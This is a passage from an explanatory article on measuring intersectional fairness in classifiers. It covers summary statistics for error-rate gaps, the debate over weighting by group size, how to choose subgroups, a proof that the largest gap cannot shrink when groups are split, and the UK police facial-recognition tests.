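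The last summary comes from information theory. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, measure how much a person's prediction reveals about their group, among people with the same true outcome. This quantity, the mutual information, is zero exactly when the prediction and the group are independent, which is how Hardt, Price and Srebro defined their criteria. For a yes-or-no prediction it works out as

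$$I=\sum_g s_g\left[r_g\ln\frac{r_g}{r}+(1-r_g)\ln\frac{1-r_g}{1-r}\right].$$

For small gaps, this is roughly the average squared distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, weighted by group size and divided by $2r(1-r)$. For equalised odds, Monnier and colleagues add the values for positives and negatives, using weights the auditor chooses. They caution that raw values for different criteria are not on the same scale. Dividing by the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is to begin with, puts them on a common range.

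The ranking of classifiers can also depend on whether one adds the TPR and FPR gaps in equalised odds or takes the larger. A classifier with gaps of 10 points in both does better than one with gaps of 15 and 0 points when judged on the larger gap, but worse when judged on the sum.

### Two classifiers that swap places

Suppose an invented lender has 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would repay, and is choosing between two classifiers. These are their approvals among the people who would repay:

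| | Would repay | Classifier A approves | Classifier B approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 320 (80%) | 352 (88%) |
| White women | 400 | 320 (80%) | 272 (68%) |
| Black men | 150 | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| Black women | 50 | 20 (40%) | 36 (72%) |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 780 (78%) |

Both have an overall TPR of 78%. Applied to the four cells, the six summaries come out as follows:

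| Summary of the TPR gap | A | B | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 40 points | 20 points | A |
| Ratio form, $\epsilon$ | 0.69 | 0.26 | A |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | 38 points | 10 points | A |
| Largest distance from everyone else | 40 points | 17 points | A |
| Largest distance weighted by size | 0.0095 | 0.020 | B |
| Mutual information | 0.018 | 0.025 | B |

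Classifier A does worse on the four summaries without size weights, because it halves the chances of creditworthy Black women, but better on the two size-weighted summaries. At the overall rate of 78%, 39 of the 50 Black women would get a loan. A approves 20, or 19 fewer. B approves 40 fewer white women than it would at the overall rate. Dividing 19 and 40 by the 2,000 applicants gives the figures in the fifth row.

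Before the lender can say which classifier is fairer, it has to decide whether a severe disadvantage for a few people is worse than a milder one for many. Its choice of summary also affects how the measured gap changes when the groups are split further.

### The dispute over size weighting

Kearns and colleagues added the weight because they wanted a guarantee that a gap measured in a sample would be close to the gap in the population, for every group at once. They call the weight necessary for that guarantee, and they did not mean by it that small groups matter less.

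Weighting a subgroup's rate by its share of the sample more than offsets the extra noise in small subgroups. In a sample of 10,000 people with a rate near 50%, the standard error is roughly 5 percentage points if 100 people in the subgroup count toward the rate, and 1.1 points if 2,000 do. Multiplying each standard error by the share of the sample that these people make up (1% or 20%) gives about 0.0005 for the smaller subgroup and 0.0022 for the larger. No subgroup's weighted error can exceed about 0.005 in this sample.

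Kearns and colleagues proved a general version, in which the sample needed for a given precision depends on the VC dimensions of the family of groups and the family of classifiers. The VC dimension of the family of groups measures how many different ways the family can divide up a set of people. The family of classifiers matters because the guarantee covers every classifier in it, even one chosen after looking at the data. The number of groups has surprisingly little effect, since for the $2^d$ groups that $d$ attributes define, the necessary sample grows in proportion to $d$, not to $2^d$.

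One of Foulds and colleagues' criteria for an intersectional definition is that it should protect minorities, and they object that the weight discounts minorities in particular. In their toy example, the majority has an 80% chance of a positive prediction and the minority has a 10% chance. If the minority's share of the population is $p$, the weighted gap is $0.7\,p(1-p)$. The gap is 0.175 when the minority is half the population, 0.063 when it is a tenth and 0.007 when it is a hundredth, even though each group's chance of a positive prediction stays the same. The ratio form is $\ln 8$, about 2.08, in all three cases. On the Adult census data, they computed the weighted gap for each group and found that it tended to rise with the group's size, so the smallest groups rarely determine the final figure.

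Under a limit of $\gamma=0.01$, a group with a weight of 20% may be up to 5 points from the overall rate, and a group with a weight of 5% may be up to 20 points away. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the limit has no effect on groups with a weight below 1%, because no two rates can differ by more than 100 points. A classifier could therefore pass even if it were wrong about every member of such a group.

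They turned complaints of this kind into three requirements for any solution:

- Minimal justice: the standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups, such as those that have historically suffered discrimination. It need not be higher for them either.
- Consistent conceptualisation: a measure must apply its own idea of fairness throughout. If the idea is equality, it should not quietly exempt a small number of people.
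- Incentive compatibility: nobody should be able to improve the figure by collecting less data, or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

The size-weighted measure fails the first requirement and probably the third. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 15% in one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the auditor gathers more data until the group makes up 20%, and the rates stay the same, the gap rises to 0.14. A company that wants a certificate therefore has a reason to leave the group out, although more data would probably help it serve the group better. Demographic parity fails the third requirement differently, because it rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ and so rewards deliberate mistakes.

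The incentive is the easier fault to repair. An auditor could take the weights from population figures, where they exist, instead of the dataset, so the company would gain nothing by undersampling. The weights would still discount disparities in small groups. Foulds and colleagues accept that Kearns and colleagues' definition loses its guarantees without the weight. They also grant that a utilitarian could defend the weight on the grounds that it reflects how many people a disparity affects.

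Much of the disagreement arises because people use a single number to measure both how badly a classifier treats a group and how sure an auditor can be about it. The 18-person example in Fairlearn's guide shows how either kind of measure can mislead. The unweighted gap in FPR is 1.0, based on three people, while Kearns and colleagues' formula gives 0.037 for the same data, which looks reassuring but shouldn't. It seems better to report the unweighted gap with its uncertainty, as Himmelreich and colleagues do using hypothesis tests. Auditors can then report the number of people affected separately.

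### Which attributes, and how far to split

No classifier that makes mistakes can have equal error rates in every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, someone can always wait for the results and define a group as the people the classifier got wrong. For example, the TPR is zero among creditworthy applicants whom a lender refused. An auditor must therefore fix the groups in advance and leave most possible groups out.

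In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) argues that there is no good way to choose the subgroups. Her example is a company that trains a hiring algorithm on 25 years of applications, counting employees as successful if they stayed at least four years and won at least one promotion. Most successful employees were white men, and the company hardly ever promoted Asian women, so the trained algorithm favours white men. The usual remedy is to equalise the results across combinations of race and sex.

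If Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast did well at the company, and Asian men with American citizenship and degrees from the West Coast did not, the algorithm will learn that pattern too. The auditor then has to decide whether the second group needs protection or its record is a coincidence. If every such combination counts, the splitting continues until each group is a single person. Thirty binary attributes make more than a billion cells, many of them empty. If the auditor stops earlier, the choice looks arbitrary, and the audit repeats the fault it was supposed to fix. Kearns and colleagues had named that fault "fairness gerrymandering", where a classifier looks fair on the groups someone chose to check but is unfair on their subgroups.

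Writers with more practical aims make the same complaint. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, note that a social survey may record six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations, which make 2,520 combinations. They find no clear rule for where to stop, and no sufficient moral argument for stopping at single attributes. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has equal TPRs and FPRs in every group, so some classifier always satisfies the constraints, although Wu, Blume and Yeung worry that with a thousand or more constraints none could. The danger is that only useless classifiers satisfy them all. Himmelreich and colleagues reach 2,592 subgroups for a European audit, without including age, by combining nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities with four other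 attributes.

Kong calls the first half of her dilemma "infinite regress", a term that conflates splitting groups by a fixed list of attributes with choosing that list. The splitting ends once each subgroup is a single combination of values for all the listed attributes, but there is no natural point at which to stop adding attributes to the list.

For a fixed list, Filippi and colleagues answer Kong directly by examining every level at once, so nobody has to choose between women, Black women and Black women over 40. A program goes through the data once, counting the people in each cell and, separately, those with the result of interest. It then adds these counts to get the counts for larger groups. For example, it adds Black women under 40 to Black women over 40 to get all Black women. This takes about $N+3^M$ steps for $N$ people and $M$ binary attributes, while filtering the data afresh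 for each group would take about $N\times 3^M$. With ten attributes and the 32,000 people in Adult's training set, that is roughly 91,000 steps instead of 1.9 billion.

Rates at different levels need different benchmarks, because smaller groups vary more by chance. Filippi and colleagues calculated the variation to expect if the true rates were all equal. With groups of equal size, the variance halves each time an auditor leaves one more attribute unspecified. An observed spread well above the expected variation suggests a real difference. An auditor can use these methods to decide how finely to split the groups, but not which attributes to start from.

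One suggestion is to define subgroups by the attributes that the law protects. Kong objects that the law changes. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is recent, and an audit based on older law would have missed both. Kearns and colleagues instead consider only large, structured groups, for which there is enough data. Kong responds that a group may be barely present in the data because it is oppressed, and that being "statistically meaningful" is not a reason to deserve protection.

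Her strongest case concerns a category missing from the data. The American airport scanners she describes require an operator to press a button for "male" or "female", and then flag any body that differs from the expected shape. The writer Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, sets off the alarm whichever button the operator presses. The system does not record which passengers are nonbinary, so an auditor cannot use its records to compare their FPR with that of other passengers, and none of the six summaries can reveal a gap.

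These examples also suggest how to choose subgroups. Kong holds that deciding which attributes are relevant is a political question, to be guided by knowledge of how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work. On that view, the hiring company should ask why the West Coast graduates did badly. If the pattern is due only to chance, there is no injustice to correct. There may be one if managers distrust these graduates for a reason that also harms such people elsewhere. This gives an auditor a reason to include an attribute, though people will dispute particular cases and a regulator could not apply it mechanically.

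Other replies change the terms of the question:

- Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, agree that intersectionality runs into a regress if one reads it as a thesis within any particular theory. They propose to treat it as a regulative ideal, a standard that guides inquiry without anyone ever fully meeting it. An auditor who could always split further would then have an unfinished task but not a contradiction.
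- Giuliani and Lombardi avoid listing subgroups. They train a neural network to combine all the protected attributes into one number that is as strongly related as possible to the predictions, and they measure unfairness by the strength of that relation. A small group can borrow information from similar ones, and age needs no cut-off at 40. The method as they present it compares predicted outcomes, not error rates, and somebody still has to supply the attributes.
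- Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten, in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness*, would replace cells with personas, on the grounds that protected attributes force people into fixed structures and ignore how society constructs identities.

Kong also objects that equal rates are not the same as fairness. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy department and it admits a third of each, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the imbalance in the field. She would admit a larger share of the Black women. Her argument is against demographic parity and applies only partly to equal opportunity, which requires equal admission rates among qualified applicants. If all three Black women and half the white men were qualified, equal TPRs would already mean admitting a larger share of the women, though someone who wants to correct past exclusion could still consider that too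 little.

### Disadvantages that add up and disadvantages that do not

Not every gap between cells is of the kind Crenshaw described, in which the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate ones. For any rate, one can check by computing

$$r_{\text{Black women}}-r_{\text{Black men}}-r_{\text{white women}}+r_{\text{white men}} ,$$

which is zero if the difference that sex makes is the same for Black people as for white people. In the *Gender Shades* audit, adding the separate effects of sex and skin type to Face++'s error rate for lighter men predicts 5.9% for darker women, against a measured 34.5%. For IBM the same sum predicts 18.8%, against 34.7%.

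Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures can detect such non-additive disadvantage. They generated five sets of 10,000 invented loan applicants, with sex and race each split evenly, and built a different kind of bias into each. The coefficients set the strength of each effect on the lending decision:

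| Dataset | Sex | Race | Sex and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple (additive) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded (both) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera then computed four measures on the decisions, including a ratio form and the size-weighted one. Scores were lowest without bias and rose from single-attribute to intersectional to multiple to compounded bias. When they strengthened either the additive or the interactive effect alone, all four measures rose. They concluded that the measures are more sensitive to additive bias and cannot distinguish it from interactive bias.

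The experiment only weakly supports the claim about sensitivity. Kanubala and Valera did not make the gaps the same size across datasets, so the additive dataset may simply contain larger gaps. They also drew each dataset only once. They rescaled every measure so that the lowest-scoring dataset got 0 and the highest got 1, so a score near zero for the unbiased data shows only that other datasets scored higher. When they trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its predictions, the unbiased data scored above zero on the FPR measure, which under this rescaling means that some biased dataset scored lower.

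The intersectional dataset also has a problem. Its definition of purely intersectional discrimination requires equal average rates for men and women, and for Black and white people. But a penalty on Black women alone lowers the averages for both women and Black people, unless something else offsets it. If the four subgroups are the same size, the definition fits only a chequerboard pattern, in which Black women and white men share one rate and Black men and white women share another.

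Their other conclusion, that the measures cannot distinguish the two kinds of bias, can be shown by arithmetic. In one case, four equally large cells have TPRs of 80% for white men, 70% for white women, 70% for Black men and 60% for Black women. Compared with white men, white women and Black men are each 10 points lower and Black women are 20 points lower, exactly the sum of the two separate effects. In a second case, white women have a TPR of 80%, white men and Black men 70%, and Black women 60%. Here race makes no difference among men, and white women do better than white men, so adding the effects would predict 80% for Black women, 20 points above their actual rate. All six summaries give identical results in the two cases because the four TPRs are the same and only the groups they belong to differ.

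How much this matters depends on what the figure is for. A creditworthy Black woman with a 60% chance of approval is equally badly off in both cases. A summary of the gap is enough to show that something is wrong, but a court may need more detail. Kanubala and Valera note that European and American law often does not recognise an intersectional claim unless the claimant can break it down into separate effects of each attribute, so people harmed only by the combination may have no remedy. Someone trying to repair the system also needs to know whether to look for a problem with race, with sex, or one that arises only for Black women. For these purposes, Kanubala and Valera recommend methods that separate the causes of a gap, which require a causal model.

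The four-term sum above takes less work as a first step, but its result depends on the scale. Suppose the FPR is 1% for white men, 2% for white women, 3% for Black men and 5% for Black women. Adding the differences from the white men's rate predicts 4% for Black women, which is below their actual rate, while multiplying the ratios predicts 6%, which is above it. An auditor who reports that a disadvantage is "more than additive" should say whether the comparison uses differences or ratios, and give all four rates.

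## Why the largest gap cannot shrink when groups are split

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to shortlist job applicants, 300 of whom are qualified. In this invented example, a qualified applicant's chance of being shortlisted varies with race and sex:

| | Qualified | Shortlisted | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| White women | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Black men | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
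| White men | 160 | 136 | 0.85 |
| All | 300 | 234 | 0.78 |

Women have a TPR of 0.70 (70 of 100) and men 0.82 (164 of 200), a gap of 0.12. Black applicants have a TPR of 0.63 (38 of 60) and white applicants 0.82 (196 of 240), a gap of 0.18. Among the four cells, the gap between the highest and lowest TPR is 0.35. This gap can never be smaller than the gap by sex or by race, because each group's TPR is a weighted average of its cells' TPRs, and an average always lies between the highest and lowest values that go into it.

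### A merged group's rate is a weighted average

The TPR for women can be calculated from the TPRs of Black women and white women. Of the 100 qualified women, 20 are Black and 80 are white, so

$$0.2\times 0.50+0.8\times 0.75=0.70 .$$

The plain average of 0.50 and 0.75 is 0.625, which is too low because there are four times as many qualified white women as qualified Black women.

In general, let a group $G$ consist of $k$ smaller groups that have no members in common. If group $i$ has $n_i$ qualified applicants and the classifier shortlists $t_i$ of them, then its TPR is $r_i=t_i/n_i$. Both counts add up across the smaller groups, so

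$$r_G=\frac{t_1+\dots+t_k}{n_1+\dots+n_k}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{n_i}{n_G}\,r_i ,$$

where $n_G$ is the total number of qualified applicants in $G$. The weights $n_i/n_G$ are never negative and add up to one.

The other rates are weighted averages too, but the weights differ because the denominators do:

| Rate | Weight of each smaller group |
|---|---|
| TPR | its share of the merged group's positive outcomes |
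| FPR | its share of the merged group's negative outcomes |
| Precision | its share of the merged group's positive predictions |
| Accuracy | its share of the merged group's people |

Averaging the groups' rates with the wrong weights gives the wrong combined rate. The invented lender had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 25% in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. Its precision was 83% (480 of 580) in the first group, 44% (160 of 360) in the second, and 68% (640 of 940) overall. Weighting by the number of applicants would give 64%, which is too low because the first group supplies more of the approvals. The weights for precision also change whenever the classifier's approvals change, whereas the weights for the other three rates depend only on the population.

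### From averages to the largest gap

The rest of the proof compares the extremes before and after a split. Here it is for splitting women and men by race:

1. Men have the higher TPR of the two larger groups, 0.82.
2. That figure is an average of the TPRs for Black men and white men, so they cannot both be below 0.82. White men are in fact at 0.85.
3. The highest TPR among the cells is therefore at least as high as the highest among the larger groups.
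4. Women have the lower TPR, 0.70, so Black women and white women cannot both be above 0.70. Black women are in fact at 0.50.
5. The lowest TPR among the cells is therefore at least as low as the lowest among the larger groups.
6. Splitting has not lowered the top of the range or raised the bottom, so the range cannot have narrowed.

The same steps work for any number of groups. Writing "fine" for the smaller groups and "coarse" for the larger ones,

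$$\max_{\text{fine}} r\ \ge\ \max_{\text{coarse}} r,\qquad \min_{\text{fine}} r\ \le\ \min_{\text{coarse}} r,$$

and subtracting gives

$$\max_{\text{fine}} r-\min_{\text{fine}} r\ \ge\ \max_{\text{coarse}} r-\min_{\text{coarse}} r .$$

The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest can't shrink either, by the same argument with division in place of subtraction. In the hiring example, the highest TPR is 1.17 times the lowest by sex, 1.29 times by race and 1.70 times by cell. Equalised odds involves a gap in TPR and a gap in FPR. Since neither gap can shrink, neither their sum nor the larger of the two can shrink.

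The gap stays the same when all subgroups of the top group have the same rate, all subgroups of the bottom group have the same rate, and no other subgroup's rate falls outside that range. If Black and white women both had a TPR of 0.70, and Black and white men both had 0.82, splitting by race would leave the gap at 0.12. Any difference in rates between subgroups of the top or bottom group widens the gap.

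Equal error rates among the cells therefore guarantee equal error rates among larger groups. An employer who satisfies equalised odds for all four cells also satisfies it for women and men, and for Black and white applicants. Likewise, if the largest gap among the 1,024 cells of ten binary attributes is five points, no two of the 59,049 groups at all levels differ by more than five points. However, cells can have unequal rates even when the larger groups have equal rates.

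Gaps from audits that split people differently are therefore not comparable. Two employers using the same classifier on the same applicants could report gaps of 0.12 and 0.35 if the first split applicants by sex and the second by race and sex. A regulator who ranked employers by their reported gaps would reward those who looked at the fewest attributes.

### What the result requires

The proof requires each larger group to be made up exactly of smaller groups in the comparison. It therefore doesn't show whether the gap by sex or the gap by race should be larger, because neither grouping is a split of the other. Going from two age bands (under 40, and 40 or over) to three (under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over) could shrink the gap, because the middle band straddles the old boundary, so the new bands aren't a refinement of the old ones.

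The proof requires every applicant counted in a group to be counted in one of its cells. Suppose an auditor ignores cells with fewer than 30 qualified applicants because their rates are unreliable. In the hiring example, this removes Black women and leaves three cells with TPRs from 0.70 to 0.85. The gap by cell is then 0.15, smaller than the gap of 0.18 by race. The proof no longer applies because Black women still count towards the TPR of Black applicants but are missing from the cells. An auditor who has to suppress small cells should therefore not present the remaining gap as the largest one.

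A cell with no qualified applicants has no TPR. It is safe to leave out because its weight in every average is zero. Recording its TPR as zero could create a large false gap. For ratios, the lowest rate must also be above zero.

The largest gap is guaranteed not to shrink only if each person's prediction stays the same when the auditor regroups people. The classifier may use a different threshold for each group, but comparing larger groups under one set of thresholds with subgroups under another does not show how splitting affects the gap.

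Finally, the result holds only if every small group is compared with every other, not just with those in the same part of the population. Suppose a university has two departments. One admits 80% of its applicants and the other 20%, and each admits women and men at the same rate. If 90% of men apply to the first department and 90% of women to the second, the university admits 74% of men and 26% of women. The gap between the sexes is 48 points overall, even though it is zero within each department. This is consistent with the proof because the largest gap among the four combinations of sex and department is 60 points, the difference between the departments.

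The university example does contradict a separate theorem stated by Foulds and colleagues, that if every department keeps the ratio between groups within some limit, the university as a whole does too. The theorem holds if all groups spread their applications across the departments in the same proportions, but not in general.

### Published versions of the proof

Foulds and colleagues proved the main result in 2018 for the ratio form of the gap. They rewrote their criterion as a limit on the logarithm of the highest rate minus the logarithm of the lowest. They then wrote a larger group's rate as a weighted average of its cells' rates and replaced each cell's rate with the highest one, which cannot lower the average. The same argument with the lowest rate completes the proof.

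Their theorem is about the share of each group that receives each possible prediction, regardless of the true outcome. They illustrated it with university admissions figures adapted from a well-known study of kidney stone treatments:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
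| Both | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall. This is Simpson's paradox, which arises here because three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. Splitting the groups therefore changes which gender seems to be at a disadvantage. The largest gap in admission rates still does not shrink, as the theorem requires. It is 4.6 points by gender and 16.2 by race, and it rises to 24.4 by cell. The theorem limits how the size of the largest gap can change, but it does not determine which group has the higher rate.

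Foulds and colleagues' measure, $\epsilon$, is 0.23 by gender, 0.87 by race and 1.51 by cell. These values are set by refusal rates, which differ by a larger ratio than admission rates. Across cells, the highest admission rate is only 1.35 times the lowest, but the highest refusal rate (31.3%) is 4.5 times the lowest (6.9%), and the logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.51.

Foulds and colleagues valued the result mainly because an auditor who limits the gap between cells doesn't need to write separate constraints for the larger groups. Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted measure doesn't have this property, so an auditor using it has to list every group at every level.

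Morina and colleagues extended the theorem in 2019 to the TPR, the FPR, equalised odds and base rates. By their Theorem 3.1, if any of these meets a given $\epsilon$ across all the cells, it also does so for every subset of the attributes. For the proof, they note only that Foulds and colleagues' argument can be repeated. The missing step is to exclude everyone whose true outcome is negative (for the TPR) or positive (for the FPR) before taking averages. The weights are then shares of positive or negative outcomes, as in the table above.

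Morina and colleagues assume that every cell contains people and that some of them have a positive outcome, so every TPR is defined. For every FPR to be defined, each cell must also contain someone with a negative outcome, and for ratios, the rates must be above zero. Rates close to zero can produce very large ratios. On the Adult census data, split by age, gender and race, they started from a classifier whose $\epsilon$ for the FPR was 8.14, which means the highest rate was about 3,400 times the lowest. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the estimated FPR in at least one cell must have been below 0.03%.

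In 2020 other researchers generalised the result beyond comparisons of the highest and lowest rates. Their version covers any test that compares a group's mix of correct and incorrect predictions with the whole population's, as long as the test's function is quasiconvex, meaning that its value for a combined group is never more than the largest value among the groups that make it up. So if every cell is within the limit, every group made of whole cells is too. One such function is the distance between a group's TPR and the overall TPR. In the hiring example, the largest distance from the overall TPR of 0.78 is 0.08 by sex, 0.15 by race and 0.28 by cell.

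Filippi and colleagues (2023) gave the version of the theorem that covers every level at once. They say that rates "narrow as we go up the levels", where a level is the number of attributes left open. Level 0 contains the cells and the top level is the whole population, so going up means merging groups. A reader who thinks of Black women as a "higher" level of analysis than women would therefore read the theorem backwards. Filippi and colleagues also report disparate impact as the lowest rate divided by the highest, so a higher ratio means a smaller disparity.

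Groups overlap on every level between the cells and the whole population. With two attributes, level 1 contains women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. In the hiring example, the largest gap on this level is 0.187, between men (0.820) and Black applicants (0.633). This is slightly more than the gap by race (0.183) and well above the gap by sex. From the top level down, the largest gaps are 0, 0.187 and 0.35. The proof still works with overlapping groups because every group above level 0 splits into two groups on the level below.

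A group with several attributes left open can be split in several ways, and each split limits its rate. Splitting all 300 qualified applicants by sex limits the overall TPR to between 0.70 and 0.82, and splitting them by race limits it to between 0.633 and 0.817. Both limits apply, so the TPR must lie between 0.70 and 0.817, a narrower range than either split gives alone. Filippi and colleagues derived this tighter bound but didn't need it for the theorem.

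They also simulated people with ten binary attributes who all had the same chance of success, drawing 100 people at a time from each of the 1,024 cells. The highest and lowest observed rates were furthest apart among the cells and moved towards 50% as the groups merged. With 100 people in a cell, chance alone moves its rate by about five points, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest of the 1,024 rates is roughly 30 points. The theorem also applies to noisy rates, so a gap that widens when groups are split isn't by itself evidence of unfairness to the smaller groups. Filippi and colleagues found that the range narrowed more slowly as groups merged in the Adult data, where incomes differ between groups.

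### Accuracy, F1 and the limits of the method

Filippi and colleagues' proof for accuracy contains an error, though the conclusion is right. They turn each measure into a column of ones and zeros, with one entry per person, then apply the theorem to the share of ones. For accuracy, the column should show whether the classifier was correct about each person. They define it as the true label AND the predicted label, which equals 1 only when both are 1, so it leaves out true negatives, which are also correct predictions.

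For example, a classifier might produce 40 true positives and 60 true negatives in one group of 100 people, which is 100% accuracy. In another group of 100, it might produce 40 true positives and 60 false positives, which is 40% accuracy. The faulty column has 40 ones in each group, so it shows no gap, although accuracy differs by 60 percentage points.

The fix is to enter 1 whenever the label and the prediction agree, whether both are 1 or both are 0, and 0 otherwise. The entry is then $1-\lvert y-\hat y\rvert$, and the share of ones in a group is its accuracy. The theorem applies to this column too, so the largest gap in accuracy cannot shrink when groups are split.

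At the end of their paper, Filippi and colleagues suggest looking for a mathematical description of all the measures that this kind of proof covers. A simple condition goes a long way. Suppose a measure is one quantity divided by another, $A/B$, where both quantities add up across subgroups and $B$ is positive. Then

$$\frac{A_G}{B_G}=\sum_{i}\frac{B_i}{B_G}\cdot\frac{A_i}{B_i},$$

so the merged group's value is again a weighted average, and everything else in the proof follows. The numerator doesn't have to count a subset of the people in the denominator. The condition therefore covers false positives per true positive, or money lost per loan, as well as the usual rates.

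It also covers F1, a common measure that combines precision and the TPR (it is their harmonic mean). F1 doesn't look like the share of a group with some property, but in terms of counts it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}},$$

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The numerator and denominator both add up across groups. For the two groups of loan applicants above, the first has 480 true positives, 100 false positives and 120 false negatives, giving an F1 of 81%. The second has 160, 200 and 40, giving 57%. Merging them gives $1280/1740$, or 74%, which lies between the two.

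Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the success rates on positives and negatives, does not meet the condition. The two rates have different denominators, so no single set of weights works for both.

### The police face-search test

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of the face-search software in the Police National Database can show how much difference splitting makes in practice, because it gives error rates by sex, by ethnicity and for six cells, at five match thresholds. The laboratory calls the FPR the false positive identification rate. Its denominator is the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the collection. The testers ran these searches with photographs of their volunteers, after removing each volunteer's reference picture from the collection.

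At a threshold of 0.8, to recall, the FPR was 0.04% for white people, 5.5% for Black people, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The last three figures allow a check on the averaging. The volunteers included 60 Black women and 51 Black men, and

$$\frac{60\times 9.9\%+51\times 0.4\%}{111}\approx 5.5\% .$$

Strictly, the weights should be numbers of searches, not people, but each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, so the two are nearly the same.

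The largest gaps in FPR, in percentage points, were as follows at each threshold:

| Threshold | By sex | By ethnicity | By cell | Overall TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18.5 | 39.4 | 63.2 | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 11.4 | 21.3 | 36.9 | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.9% |

In every row, the gap by cell is at least as large as the other two. At 0.80, the gap by cell is wider than the gap by ethnicity almost entirely because splitting Black people by sex raises the highest rate from 5.5% to 9.9%. The lowest rate was already near zero, so it could barely fall. The threshold has to stay fixed in these comparisons. Someone who compared ethnic groups at 0.80 with cells at 0.85 would see the gap fall from 5.5 points to 1.2 and might conclude that splitting had narrowed it.

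Twenty-four of the 401 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity and belong to none of the six cells, but the figures for women and men presumably include them. The proof therefore guarantees that the gap widens from ethnicity to cell, but not from sex to cell. The difference in percentage points is more informative here than the ratio. White men had no false matches at a threshold of 0.8, so the ratio between the highest and lowest cells is undefined. The ratio between Black and white people is about 140, but it is unreliable because the rate of 0.04% for white people probably reflects a single false match.

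The laboratory also tested the intended replacement, made by Idemia, on the same volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) leaves out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose photographs matched each other about as closely as two photographs of one person do. In the remaining comparisons, photographs of different people scored at most 3,051 on Idemia's scale, and photographs of the same person scored at least 3,981. Any threshold between those two scores gives a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero, so all the gaps are zero however the volunteers are split. At a lower threshold of 2,010, the gap in FPR again widens as groups are split, from 1.5 points by sex and 3.1 by ethnicity to 5.9 by cell. None of those differences was statistically significant, so chance may account for much of the widening.

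Perfect results on these photographs don't guarantee the same in police work. The volunteers' pictures were generally sharp and well posed, and the laboratory cautioned that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality.

### What has happened to the police system since

According to a written parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, well before the laboratory's report came out. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded to the early findings by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of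 searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%.

That drop is much steeper than expected from the laboratory test, where the TPR was still 91.9% at the strictest threshold. This may partly be because many of the lost matches were false. Poorer images in real investigations could also have lowered the scores of correct matches. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed. When Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold was in use, the Home Office and the council declined to say, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table above is closest to current practice.

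The government published the test results in December 2025. The deputy head of the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office's *Summary* of the test said that police had reissued training and guidance to users and ministers had asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

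In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that it still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and had acted on one without enough further checking. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred photographs and photographs with several faces, unlike the pictures in the laboratory's test.

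The Home Office has chosen Idemia's algorithm for a new national face-matching service, and in late 2025 it expected the algorithm to come into use during 2026. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the laboratory's evidence will inform the settings and that the department will monitor how evenly the service performs. In November 2026 the government also announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If those standards limit differences in error rates, they will have to specify which groups to compare as well as the size of the limit, because at a threshold of 0.8 the old software would pass a five-point limit on the FPR gap by sex but fail the same limit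 by ethnicity or by cell.

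## Gaps that can shrink when groups are split

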